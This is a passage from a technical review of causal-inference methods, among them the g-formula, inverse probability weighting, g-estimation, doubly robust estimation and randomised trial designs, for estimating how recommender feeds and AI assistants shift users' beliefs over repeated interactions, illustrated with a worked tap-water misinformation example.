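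The choice of method has reversed a conclusion in real data. Sterne reports in *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study* that patients on zidovudine died at 3.6 times the rate of other patients in a raw comparison. Standard adjustment for their initial CD4 count and other characteristics reduced the ratio to 2.3, which still suggested that the drug increased mortality. A weighted analysis gave a ratio of 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), suggesting that the drug saved lives.

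### The g-formula with many decisions

For more than two decisions, write ā for a whole sequence of outputs and l̄ for a whole sequence of recorded user characteristics, with a subscript when the sequence stops early. The g-formula for a fixed sequence is

E[Y(ā)] = Σ E[Y | ā, l̄] × ∏ₖ f(lₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every possible l̄. The first factor is the average final belief among users with that history. The product is the probability that users would develop those characteristics, one step at a time, under the sequence ā. In the tap-water example there is only one such characteristic, and its probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 under "always shown".

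If a policy π sets only the probabilities of its outputs, the sum also runs over every ā, with one more factor for each decision:

E[Y(π)] = Σ E[Y | ā, l̄] × ∏ₖ f(lₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ₋₁) × ∏ₖ π(aₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ).

If π is the policy that produced the log, the formula returns the observed average, 56.3 in the example. An auditor can replace π with the policy of interest and keep the other factors unchanged.

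The result is a causal effect only under three conditions. *Sequential exchangeability* requires that, given the recorded history, the system chose each output independently of the user's potential outcomes. *Positivity* requires that every output the policy might give had some chance of appearing in the data. *Consistency* requires that a user whose outputs matched the policy has the outcome the policy would have produced. The tap-water example was built to satisfy all three, but real logs can violate any of them.

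Real histories have too many combinations to tabulate an average for each one. The *parametric g-formula* replaces the table with statistical models, one for each changing characteristic and one for the final belief. A computer then uses these models to simulate users. It draws their starting characteristics, applies the policy, draws their interest on the next day, and repeats the last two steps until the end. The average final belief of the simulated users estimates the policy's value. The free software package *gfoRmula* does this for fixed sequences, dynamic rules and policies that involve chance.

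The method is flexible because a researcher can try many policies once the models are built. But it needs a correct model of how users change. If that model is slightly wrong, the error affects the next simulated day and may build up over many days.

Another problem, the *g-null paradox*, arises when a system has no effect on belief. The models that researchers ordinarily use for interest and belief generally cannot both be correct in that case, so the estimated values of two policies will differ slightly even when the true values are equal. *Causal Inference* notes that studies have still found null effects, presumably because the bias is small compared with random variation. On a platform with a hundred million users, there is very little random variation, so researchers could mistake the bias for a real effect.

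Another version of the g-formula, *iterated conditional expectation*, works backwards from the last decision. The researcher fits a model of final belief given the full history, then uses it to predict each user's belief with the last output set to whatever the policy would give. These predictions become the outcome for a model one decision earlier, and the process repeats until the first decision. In the example, users who saw the first clip get predictions of 65 or 55 depending on their interest, and the average of those predictions is again 61. This method avoids modelling and simulating users' characteristics, such as interest, but it needs a new set of regressions for each policy.

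### Weighting and marginal structural models

Weighting requires a model of the system's choices instead of a model of the user. For any sequence, a user's weight is

W = ∏ₖ 1 / f(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ),

the inverse of the product of the *propensities*, meaning the probabilities with which the system chose each output given the history. In medicine researchers must estimate these probabilities by guessing at what influenced the doctors. A recommender computes them itself, so if the platform saves them there is nothing to estimate.

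*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses this advantage for a different purpose: to keep a recommender's earlier recommendations from biasing its estimates of users' tastes. The method reweights the training data using the system's own recommendation probabilities, and it improved recommendations in simulations. It does not measure how the system changes users' true preferences, because its causal diagram treats them as fixed.

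For a single policy, the weighted average of the users who followed it is enough. But with many decisions, most of the possible sequences occur in nobody's history. A *marginal structural model* gets around this by assuming a simple relationship between the sequence and the average potential outcome, such as

E[Y(ā)] = β₀ + β₁ × (a₀ + a₁ + … + a_K),

which says that each showing adds the same amount whenever it happens. The researcher estimates β₁ with a weighted regression of belief on the number of showings. Interest goes into the weights and stays out of the regression, which is how the method avoids the error that turned 9 into 5.

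With the weights from the tap-water example, this model has β₀ = 52 and β₁ = 4.5. It correctly implies that two showings add 9 points, but it is wrong about a single showing, which it implies adds 4.5 points on either day. The g-formula gives 6 points for Monday's clip alone, because it has time to arouse interest, and 3 for Wednesday's alone. A researcher can look for such errors by adding terms to the model, such as one for recent showings, and testing whether they improve the fit.

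Marginal structural models are easy to explain, can be fitted easily with standard software, and avoid the g-null paradox. They can show whether the effect differs between groups defined at the start, such as older and younger users. Doing the same for characteristics that change later, such as interest, is unsafe because adding those to the regression brings back the original bias.

Their main weakness is that a few users with huge weights can dominate the results. Weights multiply with each decision, so an uninterested user who saw a third clip, again with probability 0.2, would count 50 times. Robins and colleagues recommend *stabilised* weights, which put the probability of the output given only past outputs on top of each fraction:

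SW = ∏ₖ f(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁) / f(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ).

Among users who saw both clips, stabilisation changes the weights from 2.5 and 10 to 0.7 and 2.8. The second weight is still four times the first, so the average for that sequence is no more precise. Precision improves when a marginal structural model combines users with different sequences. Stabilised weights also do not work for dynamic rules, which limits their use for feeds and assistants.

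Weights can also correct for users who leave the study. *Causal Inference* treats leaving as one more event in the history, with its own probability. If only half of the 40 uninterested users who saw both clips answered Friday's survey, each of the 20 who did would have a weight of 20 instead of 10. This works if the log contains whatever affected both whether people left and what they believed.

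Because weighting and the parametric g-formula use different models, the textbook recommends always using both. If their estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one model is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since both estimates can be biased in the same direction.

### Structural nested models and g-estimation

A third approach asks what each output added at the moment the system gave it. A *structural nested model* describes the effect of one last output, followed by none:

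E[Y(āₖ₋₁, aₖ, 0) − Y(āₖ₋₁, 0, 0) | L̄ₖ = l̄ₖ, Āₖ₋₁ = āₖ₋₁] = aₖ × γₖ(āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ; β).

Here the final 0 means the system gives no further output after decision k. The function γ is the size of this last "blip", and it can depend on everything that happened before. For example, a second clip might affect interested users more than others.

*G-estimation* finds the blips by subtracting them from people's beliefs. If a researcher subtracts the correct effect of the second clip from the beliefs of everyone who saw it, the adjusted beliefs should no longer differ between people with the same history who did and did not see the clip. In the tap-water example, this takes three steps.

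1. Start with the last decision. Among users who saw the first clip and became interested, beliefs average 65 with the second clip and 62 without it. Subtracting 3 makes them equal. The same number works for the other three histories, so the second clip's effect is 3.
2. Subtract 3 from everyone who saw the second clip, and compare users by the first clip alone, without adjusting for interest. The averages are now 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 52 = 58 for those who saw the first clip and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52 for those who did not. The first clip's effect is 6.
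3. Subtract 6 from everyone who saw the first clip. All groups now average 52, the value of "never shown". Adding both effects back gives 61 for "always shown".

The estimate for the first clip includes its direct effect of 2 points and the 4 points that came through interest. Ordinary regression would have missed those 4 points, because it estimates the effects of both clips at once and adjusts for interest throughout. G-estimation adjusts for interest only in the step for the second clip, where the adjustment is needed.

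When there are too many decisions and characteristics to compare averages by eye, a computer tries many values for the effect, subtracts each from the outcome, and checks whether the adjusted outcome helps predict what the system showed, given the history. The estimate is the value at which the adjusted outcome does not help.

G-estimation can show how effects vary with a user's changing state, which makes it attractive for studying feeds, where the same clip may do little to most people and a lot to someone already worried. It can also be more precise than weighting if the blip function is right. But if the researcher wrongly assumes that the effect is the same for all histories, g-estimation can be biased where weighting would not be. Evaluating a dynamic rule also takes extra work, because the blips apply to users in particular states and the researcher has to work out how many users would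 be in each. This is easy in the example, where the first clip adds 6 for everyone and the second adds 3 for the 60% who become interested, giving 52 + 6 + 1.8 = 59.8.

Until recently, g-estimation also lacked flexible methods for outcomes that measure the time until an event, according to *Using generalized linear models to implement g-estimation for survival data* (Seaman, Keogh and colleagues, 2021). The time until a user quits a platform is one such outcome.

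Both structural models work poorly when there are many decisions. Qian argues that with hundreds of decision points, the models need more parameters than the data can support, unless researchers add restrictive assumptions that are often unrealistic for human behaviour. He proposes comparing policies that differ at only one decision.

### Doubly robust estimators

The g-formula needs a correct model of users' beliefs, and weighting needs a correct model of the system's choices. *Doubly robust* estimators use both models and give the right answer in large samples if either one is correct, even if the researcher doesn't know which.

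For "always shown" in the two-decision example, one such estimator is the average over all users of

b₀ + (A₀ / p₀) × (b₁ − b₀) + (A₀A₁ / p₀p₁) × (Y − b₁).

Here b₁ is the predicted final belief given what the log contains just before the second decision, b₀ is the prediction before the first decision, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of showing each clip. The first term is the g-formula's estimate. The other two correct it by adding a weighted average of the prediction errors.

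Suppose the belief model leaves out interest and predicts 63.6 for everyone, the raw average of the users who saw both clips. Interested users in that group are 1.4 points above the prediction, and the others are 8.6 points below it. In the weighted population these errors count 600 and 400 times, so they average −2.6. Adding that to 63.6 gives 61.

Now suppose the belief model is correct but the weights are wrong, because the researcher mistakenly thinks the feed ignored interest. The prediction errors average zero both among interested users and among the rest, so they still average zero under the wrong weights, and the estimate stays at 61.

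*Longitudinal targeted minimum loss-based estimation* (TMLE) builds the correction into the predictions. It combines the weights with the backward version of the g-formula.

1. Estimate the propensities, and use them to calculate each user's weight up to each decision.
2. Take the users who have followed the policy through the last decision. Fit a model that predicts their final belief from their history, with the weight as an additional predictor.
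3. Use the model's predictions as the outcome for a similar model one decision earlier, and continue back to the first.
4. Average the final set of predictions over all users.

Adding the weight as a predictor forces the weighted errors to average zero at each stage, so the final estimate needs no correction. If the outcome is the share of users who believe the water is unsafe, a correction added afterwards could push the estimate above 100% in a small sample, but TMLE can keep it between 0% and 100%. TMLE is also slightly more robust than the term "doubly robust" suggests, because the estimate remains correct if the propensities are right for the early decisions and the belief models are right for all the later ones.

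*Causal Inference* traces this estimator to work by Bang and Robins in 2005 and says that heavy computation and a lack of convenient software have limited its use. The estimate can be biased if both kinds of model are wrong, and no combination of models can correct for a confounder missing from the log. Very large weights remain a problem, though a good belief model reduces the errors they magnify.

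Double robustness offers less protection to a platform that saves its own propensities than it does in medicine, because one of the two models is already known to be correct. A belief model can still make the estimate more precise.

### Machine-learning versions

All these methods involve predicting either what the system will show or what the user will believe, and researchers increasingly use machine learning for this. Since 2018, several groups have built neural-network versions of weighting and the g-formula for treatments that vary over time.

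Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments*, go further and estimate how the effect differs between patients with different histories. Their method is *Neyman-orthogonal*, which means that small errors in the prediction models have almost no effect on the final estimate. This is useful because flexible models need a lot of data to become accurate and always have some error. The method is intended for medical decisions and was tested on synthetic, partly synthetic and real data. The treatment lasts for a limited period, after which care returns to normal, and the outcome comes later. A comparable study of a feed could estimate how two weeks of newest-first posts would affect beliefs three months afterwards.

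A more powerful prediction model does not solve the feedback problem by itself. Garriga and colleagues point to an earlier method that uses a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, but assumes that treatment does not affect a patient's later characteristics. In the tap-water example, this means assuming that the first clip could not make anyone interested. The method's estimate would be 5 points instead of 9, however well the network predicted beliefs.

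## What these methods demand of the data

The tap-water log was designed to be easy to analyze. It recorded everything the feed used, and it treated all slanted clips as alike. The feed gave every user some chance of seeing each clip. The users did not influence one another, and all 1,000 of them answered the survey. Real logs fail to meet most of these conditions. Platforms could easily prevent some of the failures by keeping better records, but others limit which questions anyone can answer.

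### Recording what the system knew

Sequential exchangeability requires a record of whatever links the system's choices to users' potential outcomes. Platforms should have one, because a recommender computes its choices from stored data. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies lose this advantage through ordinary engineering.

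In their example, a team trains a recommender on one user feature, such as age, then improves its recommendations by adding a second, such as recent searches. The second feature is too hard to maintain, so the team drops it and retrains the old model on the latest log. In that log, searches influenced both what people saw and what they clicked, but the retrained model ignores them, so its estimates are confounded. In a simulation, clicks fell the next day and recovered once the simpler system was training on the log of its own recommendations. If the company instead compares the two versions in a randomised test and trains both on the combined log, the error lasts as long as the test.

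An outside researcher has the same problem whenever the records leave out something the system used, such as an assistant's stored memories or a web page it looked up.

The simplest remedy is to save the propensity of each output when the system makes its choice. If the tap-water log had no search records but stored the probability of each clip, 0.8 or 0.2, the weights would be the same as before, and so would the answers of 61 and 52. Estimating the probabilities afterwards is a weaker substitute because it requires the missing features. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to do this, using classifiers to estimate how likely the assistant was to choose each tool and style of reply.

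Saved propensities cover only the system's choices, not the users'. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study logs in which the same traits affect which language model people use and how they judge its answers. They prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with a simulator that replays each model on saved contexts, is enough to recover each model's value. The log can only make the estimate more precise. This works for scoring replies, but replaying a model does not show how a person would have changed after a month of using it.

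If the missing information can't be recovered, *sensitivity analysis* can show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the log has neither searches nor propensities for the 500 users who saw Monday's clip. Average belief is 63.6 among those who also saw Wednesday's clip and 54.7 among the others, a gap of 8.8 points. The bias from a hidden trait is roughly the number of points it adds to belief, multiplied by how much more common it is among those who saw Wednesday's clip. A trait that adds 10 points would have to be 88 percentage points more common among them to explain the whole gap, which is hard to believe, so the clip probably had some effect. In this example the hidden trait is interest, which adds 10 points and is 58 percentage points more common, so 5.8 points of the gap are bias and 3 are the clip's effect.

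The bounds from a sensitivity analysis widen as decisions accumulate. If hidden information could change the odds of each output by a factor of at most 1.1, a user's weight could be wrong by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17, after 30 decisions.

*Proximal* methods try to correct for the hidden trait using two imperfect signs of it. Suppose a feed responds to users' anxiety in a way the log does not record. Two signs of that anxiety might be late-night use and worry about food safety, reported in a survey before the first clip. Adjusting for either one would remove only part of the confounding, because both are noisy. In the simplest version, the researcher predicts the survey answer from late-night use and the clip each person saw, then adjusts for the prediction instead of the answer.

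This requires that late-night use be related to the final belief only through anxiety and the clip, and that the survey answer be related to late-night use and to the feed's choice only through anxiety. Data cannot fully confirm either condition. If anxiety changes over time, the researcher needs new signs of it at each stage.

### Outputs that could have been different

Positivity fails if a feed always shows the highest-scoring post, because every other post then has zero probability of being shown. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates one policy's value from data collected under another. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail badly when the original ranker had no randomness. It proposes a method that relies on the randomness in users' clicks instead. This may help predict clicks, but clicks also reflect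 users' interests, so using the method to study beliefs could bring confounding back.

Some rankers experiment a little. Suppose one shows its top choice 95% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,000 posts. Each lower-ranked post then has a 0.00005 probability of being shown, so a user who saw one would have a weight of 20,000.

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes treatments that could never occur in the data from those that could but hardly ever do. When a treatment is very rare, a regression still produces an estimate, but it depends mostly on the shape the model assumes. The paper also describes a conflict between positivity and exchangeability. Adjusting for more characteristics helps remove confounding, but it leaves fewer comparable people who got a different treatment.

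In long studies, gaps in what people are shown often appear after the start, for instance when a feed learns someone's tastes and then shows them only content that matches. According to *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025), weighting people by their starting characteristics cannot fix these gaps, and conditioning directly on later characteristics risks collider bias.

More randomness in the feed would restore positivity, but Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, warn that random recommendations hurt users' experience and profits. A platform can limit this harm by deciding in advance what it will want to compare. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose a data-collection policy that makes later estimates reliable. For example, a platform that plans to evaluate a newest-first feed would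 learn more from occasionally showing newest-first lists than from showing random posts as often.

A researcher who cannot get such data can report a range. Koo and colleagues estimate what the data support and put limits on the rest by assuming that outcomes cannot change too quickly as exposure changes. Suppose users in a log saw at most 20 slanted clips a month, and a new policy would show 25. If each extra clip can move belief by at most half a point, belief under the new policy is within 2.5 points of its level at 20 clips. The researcher has to assume the half-point limit because the data cannot supply it. When Koo and colleagues reanalysed a study of pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers, even modest allowances of this kind made apparent protective effects uncertain.

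### Why long sequences run out of users

Even with perfect randomisation at every step, a long log may contain nobody who followed the policy being studied. Suppose a feed tosses a coin each day to decide whether to show a user a crime clip, and a researcher wants to know the effect of showing one every day. Half the users match this sequence on the first day, a quarter for two days, and about one in a million for 20 days, and the same is true of any other fixed sequence. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, calculates that a trial with just ten yes-or-no treatments would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99% chance of including every possible sequence.

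Evaluating a smaller change of policy makes much better use of the data. The last column of this table is for a feed that shows the clip each day with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5.

| Days | Users out of 1,000,000 who match "every day" | Effective sample for 0.5 → 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 977 | 676,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 456,000 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 308,000 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 19,800 |

To evaluate the smaller change, a researcher multiplies a user's weight by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for each day with a clip and by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for each day without. The factors average 1, but their squares average (1.44 + 0.64) / 2 = 1.04. Dividing the number of users by 1.04 once for each day gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted users who would give about the same precision. It falls by a factor of about 3 over 30 days and about 50 over 100 days.

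The smaller change is easier to evaluate because it would produce users much like those already in the log. Users see an average of 15 crime clips over 30 days. The smaller change would raise that average to 18, and nearly one user in five has already seen at least 18 by chance. Almost certainly none of the million users has seen 30, the number they would see under the larger change.

Over a year, raising the probability even to 0.6 would shrink the effective sample by a factor of more than a million. Limiting the reduction to a factor of about 3 would mean raising the probability only to about 0.527.

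Researchers can easily miss this problem. In a worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights grows from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated sequences was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the rare sequences with enormous weights never appeared in the sample. A low variance estimate in a long study may therefore mean that the data are missing such sequences.

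Making the original policy more random is not enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the variance of weighting grows exponentially even when the logs are uniformly random and the target policy is fixed. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) adds that, when users can be in very many states, no method can avoid this exponential growth in general without further assumptions.

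Researchers often assume that a user's recorded current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. They can then reweight the states at each step instead of multiplying weights over the whole history. For a feed, that state would have to reflect how all the earlier clips changed the user, which is what the study is trying to find out. Fresh and Shin consider it a strong assumption that conversations have such a state at all, and think the state would be even harder to observe.

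### Asking about smaller changes

Kennedy's *incremental interventions* multiply the odds of a treatment by a chosen factor δ instead of giving the treatment to everyone. If the original probability is π, the new one is

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 1.5, a probability of 50% becomes 60%, and 5% becomes 7.3%. Probabilities of 0% and 100% do not change, so the new policy never produces an output that could not have appeared in the log. The method therefore does not require positivity, but it still requires consistency and exchangeability.

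In the tap-water example, δ = 1.5 raises the probability of showing the clip from 0.5 to 0.6 on Monday, and on Wednesday from 0.8 to 0.86 for interested users and from 0.2 to 0.27 for the rest. The g-formula gives an average belief of 57.2, compared with 56.3 under the original feed. Repeating this for many values of δ produces a single curve relating average belief to how strongly the feed favours the clips, however many decisions the feed makes.

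*Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (Kim, Kennedy and Naimi, 2019) applies the method to a trial of low-dose aspirin and pregnancy. The trial had 1,228 participants and ran for 89 weeks, but very few women were still taking aspirin as instructed late in the study, so the data contained little information about the effect of taking it every week. It was more realistic to estimate what would happen if the odds of taking it each week were somewhat higher or lower.

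Kennedy acknowledges that incremental effects are better for describing than for recommending. They could show whether a feed that favoured crime clips slightly more would leave its users more worried, but not what would happen if the platform replaced the feed with a newest-first list, because that could change most of what people see.

*Modified treatment policies* adjust the amount of treatment each person would otherwise get. Koo and colleagues give the example of reducing everyone's exposure to pesticides by 20%. A feed could similarly remove one in five of the slanted clips each user would have seen. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) explains that this can make positivity easier to satisfy, because the new amount can depend on the old one instead of being the same for everyone. Researchers can also make the change only where the data support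 it. But that answers a different question, and Koo and colleagues prefer to keep the original question and report bounds.

### When the treatment keeps changing

Consistency is doubtful when a label such as "slanted clip" covers clips with different effects. Suppose 90% of the clips in a log are mild and add 2 points to belief, while 10% are alarming and add 12. The average effect for that mix is 3 points per clip. A new feed with equal numbers of each would add 7 points per clip on average, but researchers could not predict this from a log that recorded only "slanted". Storing the clips themselves would let researchers divide the category later.

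With assistants, exact repetition is practically impossible. If each word of a 100-word reply had a probability of one half, the whole reply would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) deals with this by giving weight to similar sentences as well as identical ones, which avoids huge weights but introduces a little bias. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method that does not use the probabilities of replies. These methods are promising for evaluating the quality of answers. For beliefs, a researcher would have to check that sentences the software rates as similar also affect people similarly, because "You should call your sister" and "You shouldn't call your sister" are nearly identical as text but give opposite advice.

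The health-coaching study reduced each reply to a choice of tool and style, which made the data manageable. Fewer than 0.3% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50. But the study evaluated replies one turn at a time and did not claim to have found the long-term value of a policy.

Researchers who compare whole policies have to account for updates to the model, though they do not need it to give the same reply every time. They can pay for access to a fixed version, or record the version used in every conversation and treat each version as a separate policy. If the company does not disclose its updates, researchers can send the assistant the same test questions every day and look for sudden changes in its answers. They could also define the treatment as the product with all its updates, but then the result describes only that product during the months of the study.

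### Users who affect one another

The definitions so far assume that a person's outcome depends only on what the system shows that person. Statisticians call violations of this assumption *interference*. For example, a woman on a newest-first feed may hear about a burglary from a neighbour whose feed is full of crime. Most recommenders also use one person's clicks to choose what to show others, and video creators change what they make when the ranking changes. Researchers often assume that these effects don't occur. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a study of optimising recommendations for long-term engagement, makes this assumption explicitly.

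Even a perfect randomised trial can badly misestimate the effect of changing everyone's feed. Suppose a ranked feed raises its user's worry about crime by 4 points, and friends' ranked feeds raise it by up to 4 more, in proportion to the share of friends who have one. In a trial that gives half of all users the ranked feed, both groups gain about 2 points through friends. The difference between the groups is 4 points, but giving the ranked feed to everyone instead of nobody would add 8.

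To measure the full 8 points, researchers could randomise whole towns or groups of friends, so that most of a person's contacts are on the same feed. This requires a record of who is connected to whom, and it reduces the sample from millions of people to perhaps a few hundred groups. Without such data, a study can still estimate the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. That estimate helps someone decide whether to switch feeds, but a regulator deciding about the whole platform needs the full effect.

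Interference is probably weaker for assistants, since most conversations are private. But people repeat what a chatbot has told them, and a model may learn from one user's conversations before it talks to the next.

### People who leave because of the system

If people delete the app but still answer the final survey, their outcomes are still measured, and their quitting is part of the policy's effect. Data go missing only when people stop answering the survey too.

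Suppose a feed's users all start at 50 on a 100-point scale of how dangerous they believe the other party is. The feed infuriates 20% of them, who rise to 80, and the rest stay at 50, so the true average becomes 56. If all the infuriated users leave before the follow-up survey, the researcher finds an average of 50 and may conclude that the feed had no effect.

Weighting can correct for this if the log records what determines who leaves, but Kim and colleagues also require everyone to have some chance of staying. In one set of their simulations, where about 45% of people dropped out, the average error was 0.91 for an estimator that discarded them and 0.55 for the corrected one. When about 5% dropped out, the two did equally well. Weighting would not help in the example above, because every infuriated user leaves and no similar person remains to represent them.

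The best remedy for dropout is to contact participants by email or phone instead of through the platform, and to pay those who have left to answer one last survey. Surveying even a random sample of leavers helps, because each can represent several others. If none can be reached, researchers can report the full range of averages that the missing answers allow. If 20% of answers on a 0-to-100 scale are missing and the rest average 50, the true average could be anywhere from 40 to 60, which is too wide a range to detect effects of a few points.

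### Correcting estimates of what users like

Krauth and colleagues (2022) apply sequential weighting to correct for feedback loops. In their simulations, a recommender repeatedly shows items, collects ratings and retrains on those ratings. The method gives more weight to ratings of unlikely recommendations by dividing each new rating's influence on training by the probability that the system would have recommended that item, given its estimates from the previous round.

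The basic version requires that any set of items could go to any set of users in any round. Most recommenders violate this because they do not show people the same film twice. Krauth and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, which requires only that each item has a chance of reaching each user in at least one round. This version assumes that a user would respond to an item in the same way whenever it appeared, and that one recommendation does not affect the ratings of other recommendations in the same round.

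In a test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. The correction made recommendations vary more from user to user in one simulated environment but less in another, where feedback had not been causing their similarity.

Because the method treats true preferences as fixed, it cannot measure how a recommender changes them. Krauth and colleagues suggest an extension in which preferences change over time, but not in response to recommendations. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) include that effect in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*. In their diagram, what a user has already seen influences how much they like the next item, as when someone tires of action films after watching too many. But their aim is to recommend a wider range of items rather than to measure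 this effect. Later studies have used weighting to estimate clicks, ratings and satisfaction, but apparently none has used it to measure how a real feed changes its users' beliefs.

### Measuring beliefs and preferences

Preferences inferred from behaviour are a risky outcome measure, because the recommender affects which preferences users have a chance to reveal. If one feed shows 20 gardening videos a week and another shows two, users of the first will click on more gardening videos even if their tastes are identical. A correction like Krauth and colleagues' could reduce this problem if researchers applied it separately to short periods, so that tastes could differ from one period to the next. A simpler solution is to show users of both feeds the same selection of videos from time to time, for example a random one, and compare their choices. Inferring beliefs from chat transcripts has a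 similar weakness, since the assistant influences which subjects come up.

Surveys can ask about beliefs, but answers vary randomly from day to day. This random error makes effects look smaller in SD units, though it does not bias a difference measured in scale points. If 36% of the variation in answers is noise, a true effect of 0.10 SD appears as 0.08 SD. Random error in a confounder is worse. If the tap-water feed used exact records of interest but the researcher had only a rough survey measure, adjusting for that measure would leave some confounding.

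Repeated surveys can also change what they measure. Someone asked every week whether the tap water is safe may start to wonder, search for information, and get more clips about it. Surveying each feed's users equally often does not fully solve this, because those searches may affect only one of the feeds. Researchers can check by randomly assigning some users to answer every survey and others to answer only the last one. If the feed's effect is similar in both groups, the surveys probably did not distort it much.

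*Demand effects* occur when people guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. They are a particular risk in chatbot experiments, where participants may be asked about a topic right after a chatbot has spent ten minutes persuading them about it. Asking the question days later, in a survey that appears unrelated and covers many topics, makes the purpose harder to guess. A choice with real consequences, such as which charity gets a donation, gives participants a reason not to pretend. Researchers can also tell a random group of participants which answer they hope to get. If this barely changes the answers, subtler hints are unlikely to explain a large effect.

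### What to record at each interaction

A log that could support these methods would need at least the following for every output:

- a stable pseudonym for the user and the exact time, including visits on which the user did nothing
- everything the system used to make its choice, including stored memories, hidden instructions and any documents it looked up
- the output itself, in full, with the position of each item on the screen
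- the alternatives the system considered, and the probability it gave to each one, saved at the time
- the version of the model, its settings, and any experiment the user was part of
- what the user did next, including skipping, replying, sharing or closing the app
- whether the output came through another user, and which one
- the date and wording of every survey question, who got it, and who did not answer
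- whether the user has left the platform or the study, and when

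## Experiments that randomise the same user many times

Researchers who randomise the outputs users see can guarantee sequential exchangeability and positivity, which researchers analysing a log have to assume. They draw each output with known probabilities, so the choice does not depend on anyone's potential outcomes and every option has some chance of being shown. Users may still leave the study or influence one another. The cumulative effect researchers can measure depends on how often they randomise and which users they include.

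| Design | What the lottery assigns | Cumulative effect it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term holdout | A policy to each person, once | Replacing one whole policy with another |
| Switchback | A policy to the whole system, period by period | Replacing the policy for everyone, if earlier periods' effects fade quickly |
| Sequential multiple assignment trial | A treatment to each person, at two or three stages | Following one adaptive rule instead of another |
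| Micro-randomised trial | An output to each person, at tens or hundreds of moments | Changing one decision within the trial's own policy |

### Holdouts, switchbacks and staged trials

In a long-term holdout, a platform keeps a random group of users on the reference policy for months or years while everyone else gets the system under study. The difference between the groups is the cumulative effect, and measuring it requires no weights or model of how users change. But each holdout compares only two policies and provides little evidence about which outputs caused a difference.

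The reference group is essential because people change even without the intervention being tested. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Researchers who followed only the participants whose chatbot got daily summaries might have attributed these changes to the summaries.

A *switchback* turns a policy on and off at random for a whole system, such as every user in a city. Everyone switches together, so a woman on the newest-first feed doesn't hear about burglaries from a neighbour on the ranked feed. The difficulty is *carryover*, in which outcomes in one period depend on the policy in earlier periods. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), the statistician William Cochran was the first to discuss this risk formally, in 1939.

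In a study of beliefs, carryover is most of what researchers want to measure. Suppose a feed adds 0.05 SD to a belief each week and 90% of the accumulated shift carries over to the next week. Running the feed permanently would shift the belief by 0.50 SD. If researchers instead turn the feed on or off each week by coin toss, the "on" and "off" weeks start from the same average level, so they differ by only 0.05 SD.

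Longer periods help, especially if researchers discard the start of each one as a *burn-in*. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that when carryover fades at a steady rate, halving the error takes an experiment about eight times as long with a standard switchback, but a little over four times as long with well-chosen burn-ins. In the example, though, the previous policy's influence takes 29 weeks to fall below 5%, so even a four-year experiment would have room for only a few coin tosses. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that the number of tosses limits precision, however many users there are. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers a test that allows for carryover, but researchers have to know how long the carryover lasts. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations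 in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists significant carryover among the conditions that can make the design unsuitable. Switchbacks are therefore better for measuring immediate behaviour, such as clicks, than slow changes in belief.

A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART) randomises each person at a few stages, and the options at a later stage can depend on how the person responded to the earlier one. Suppose researchers randomly give 400 people an assistant with memory and another 400 the same assistant without it. After a month, they randomise again anyone who has begun to confide in the assistant more than in friends. Half get a version that suggests calling a friend, and the rest keep the version they had.

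One rule this trial can evaluate is "memory, then suggestions for anyone who confides more". If 200 of the 400 people with memory begin to confide more, the treatment follows this rule for the 200 who did not and for about 100 of those who did. Ordinary inverse probability weighting gives each person in the first group a weight of 2 and each person in the second a weight of 4, so that together they represent all 800 people. The same trial can evaluate three other rules. This design suits a company deciding when to step in, but it cannot cover hundreds of outputs, because each new stage divides the participants further.

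### Randomising at every decision point

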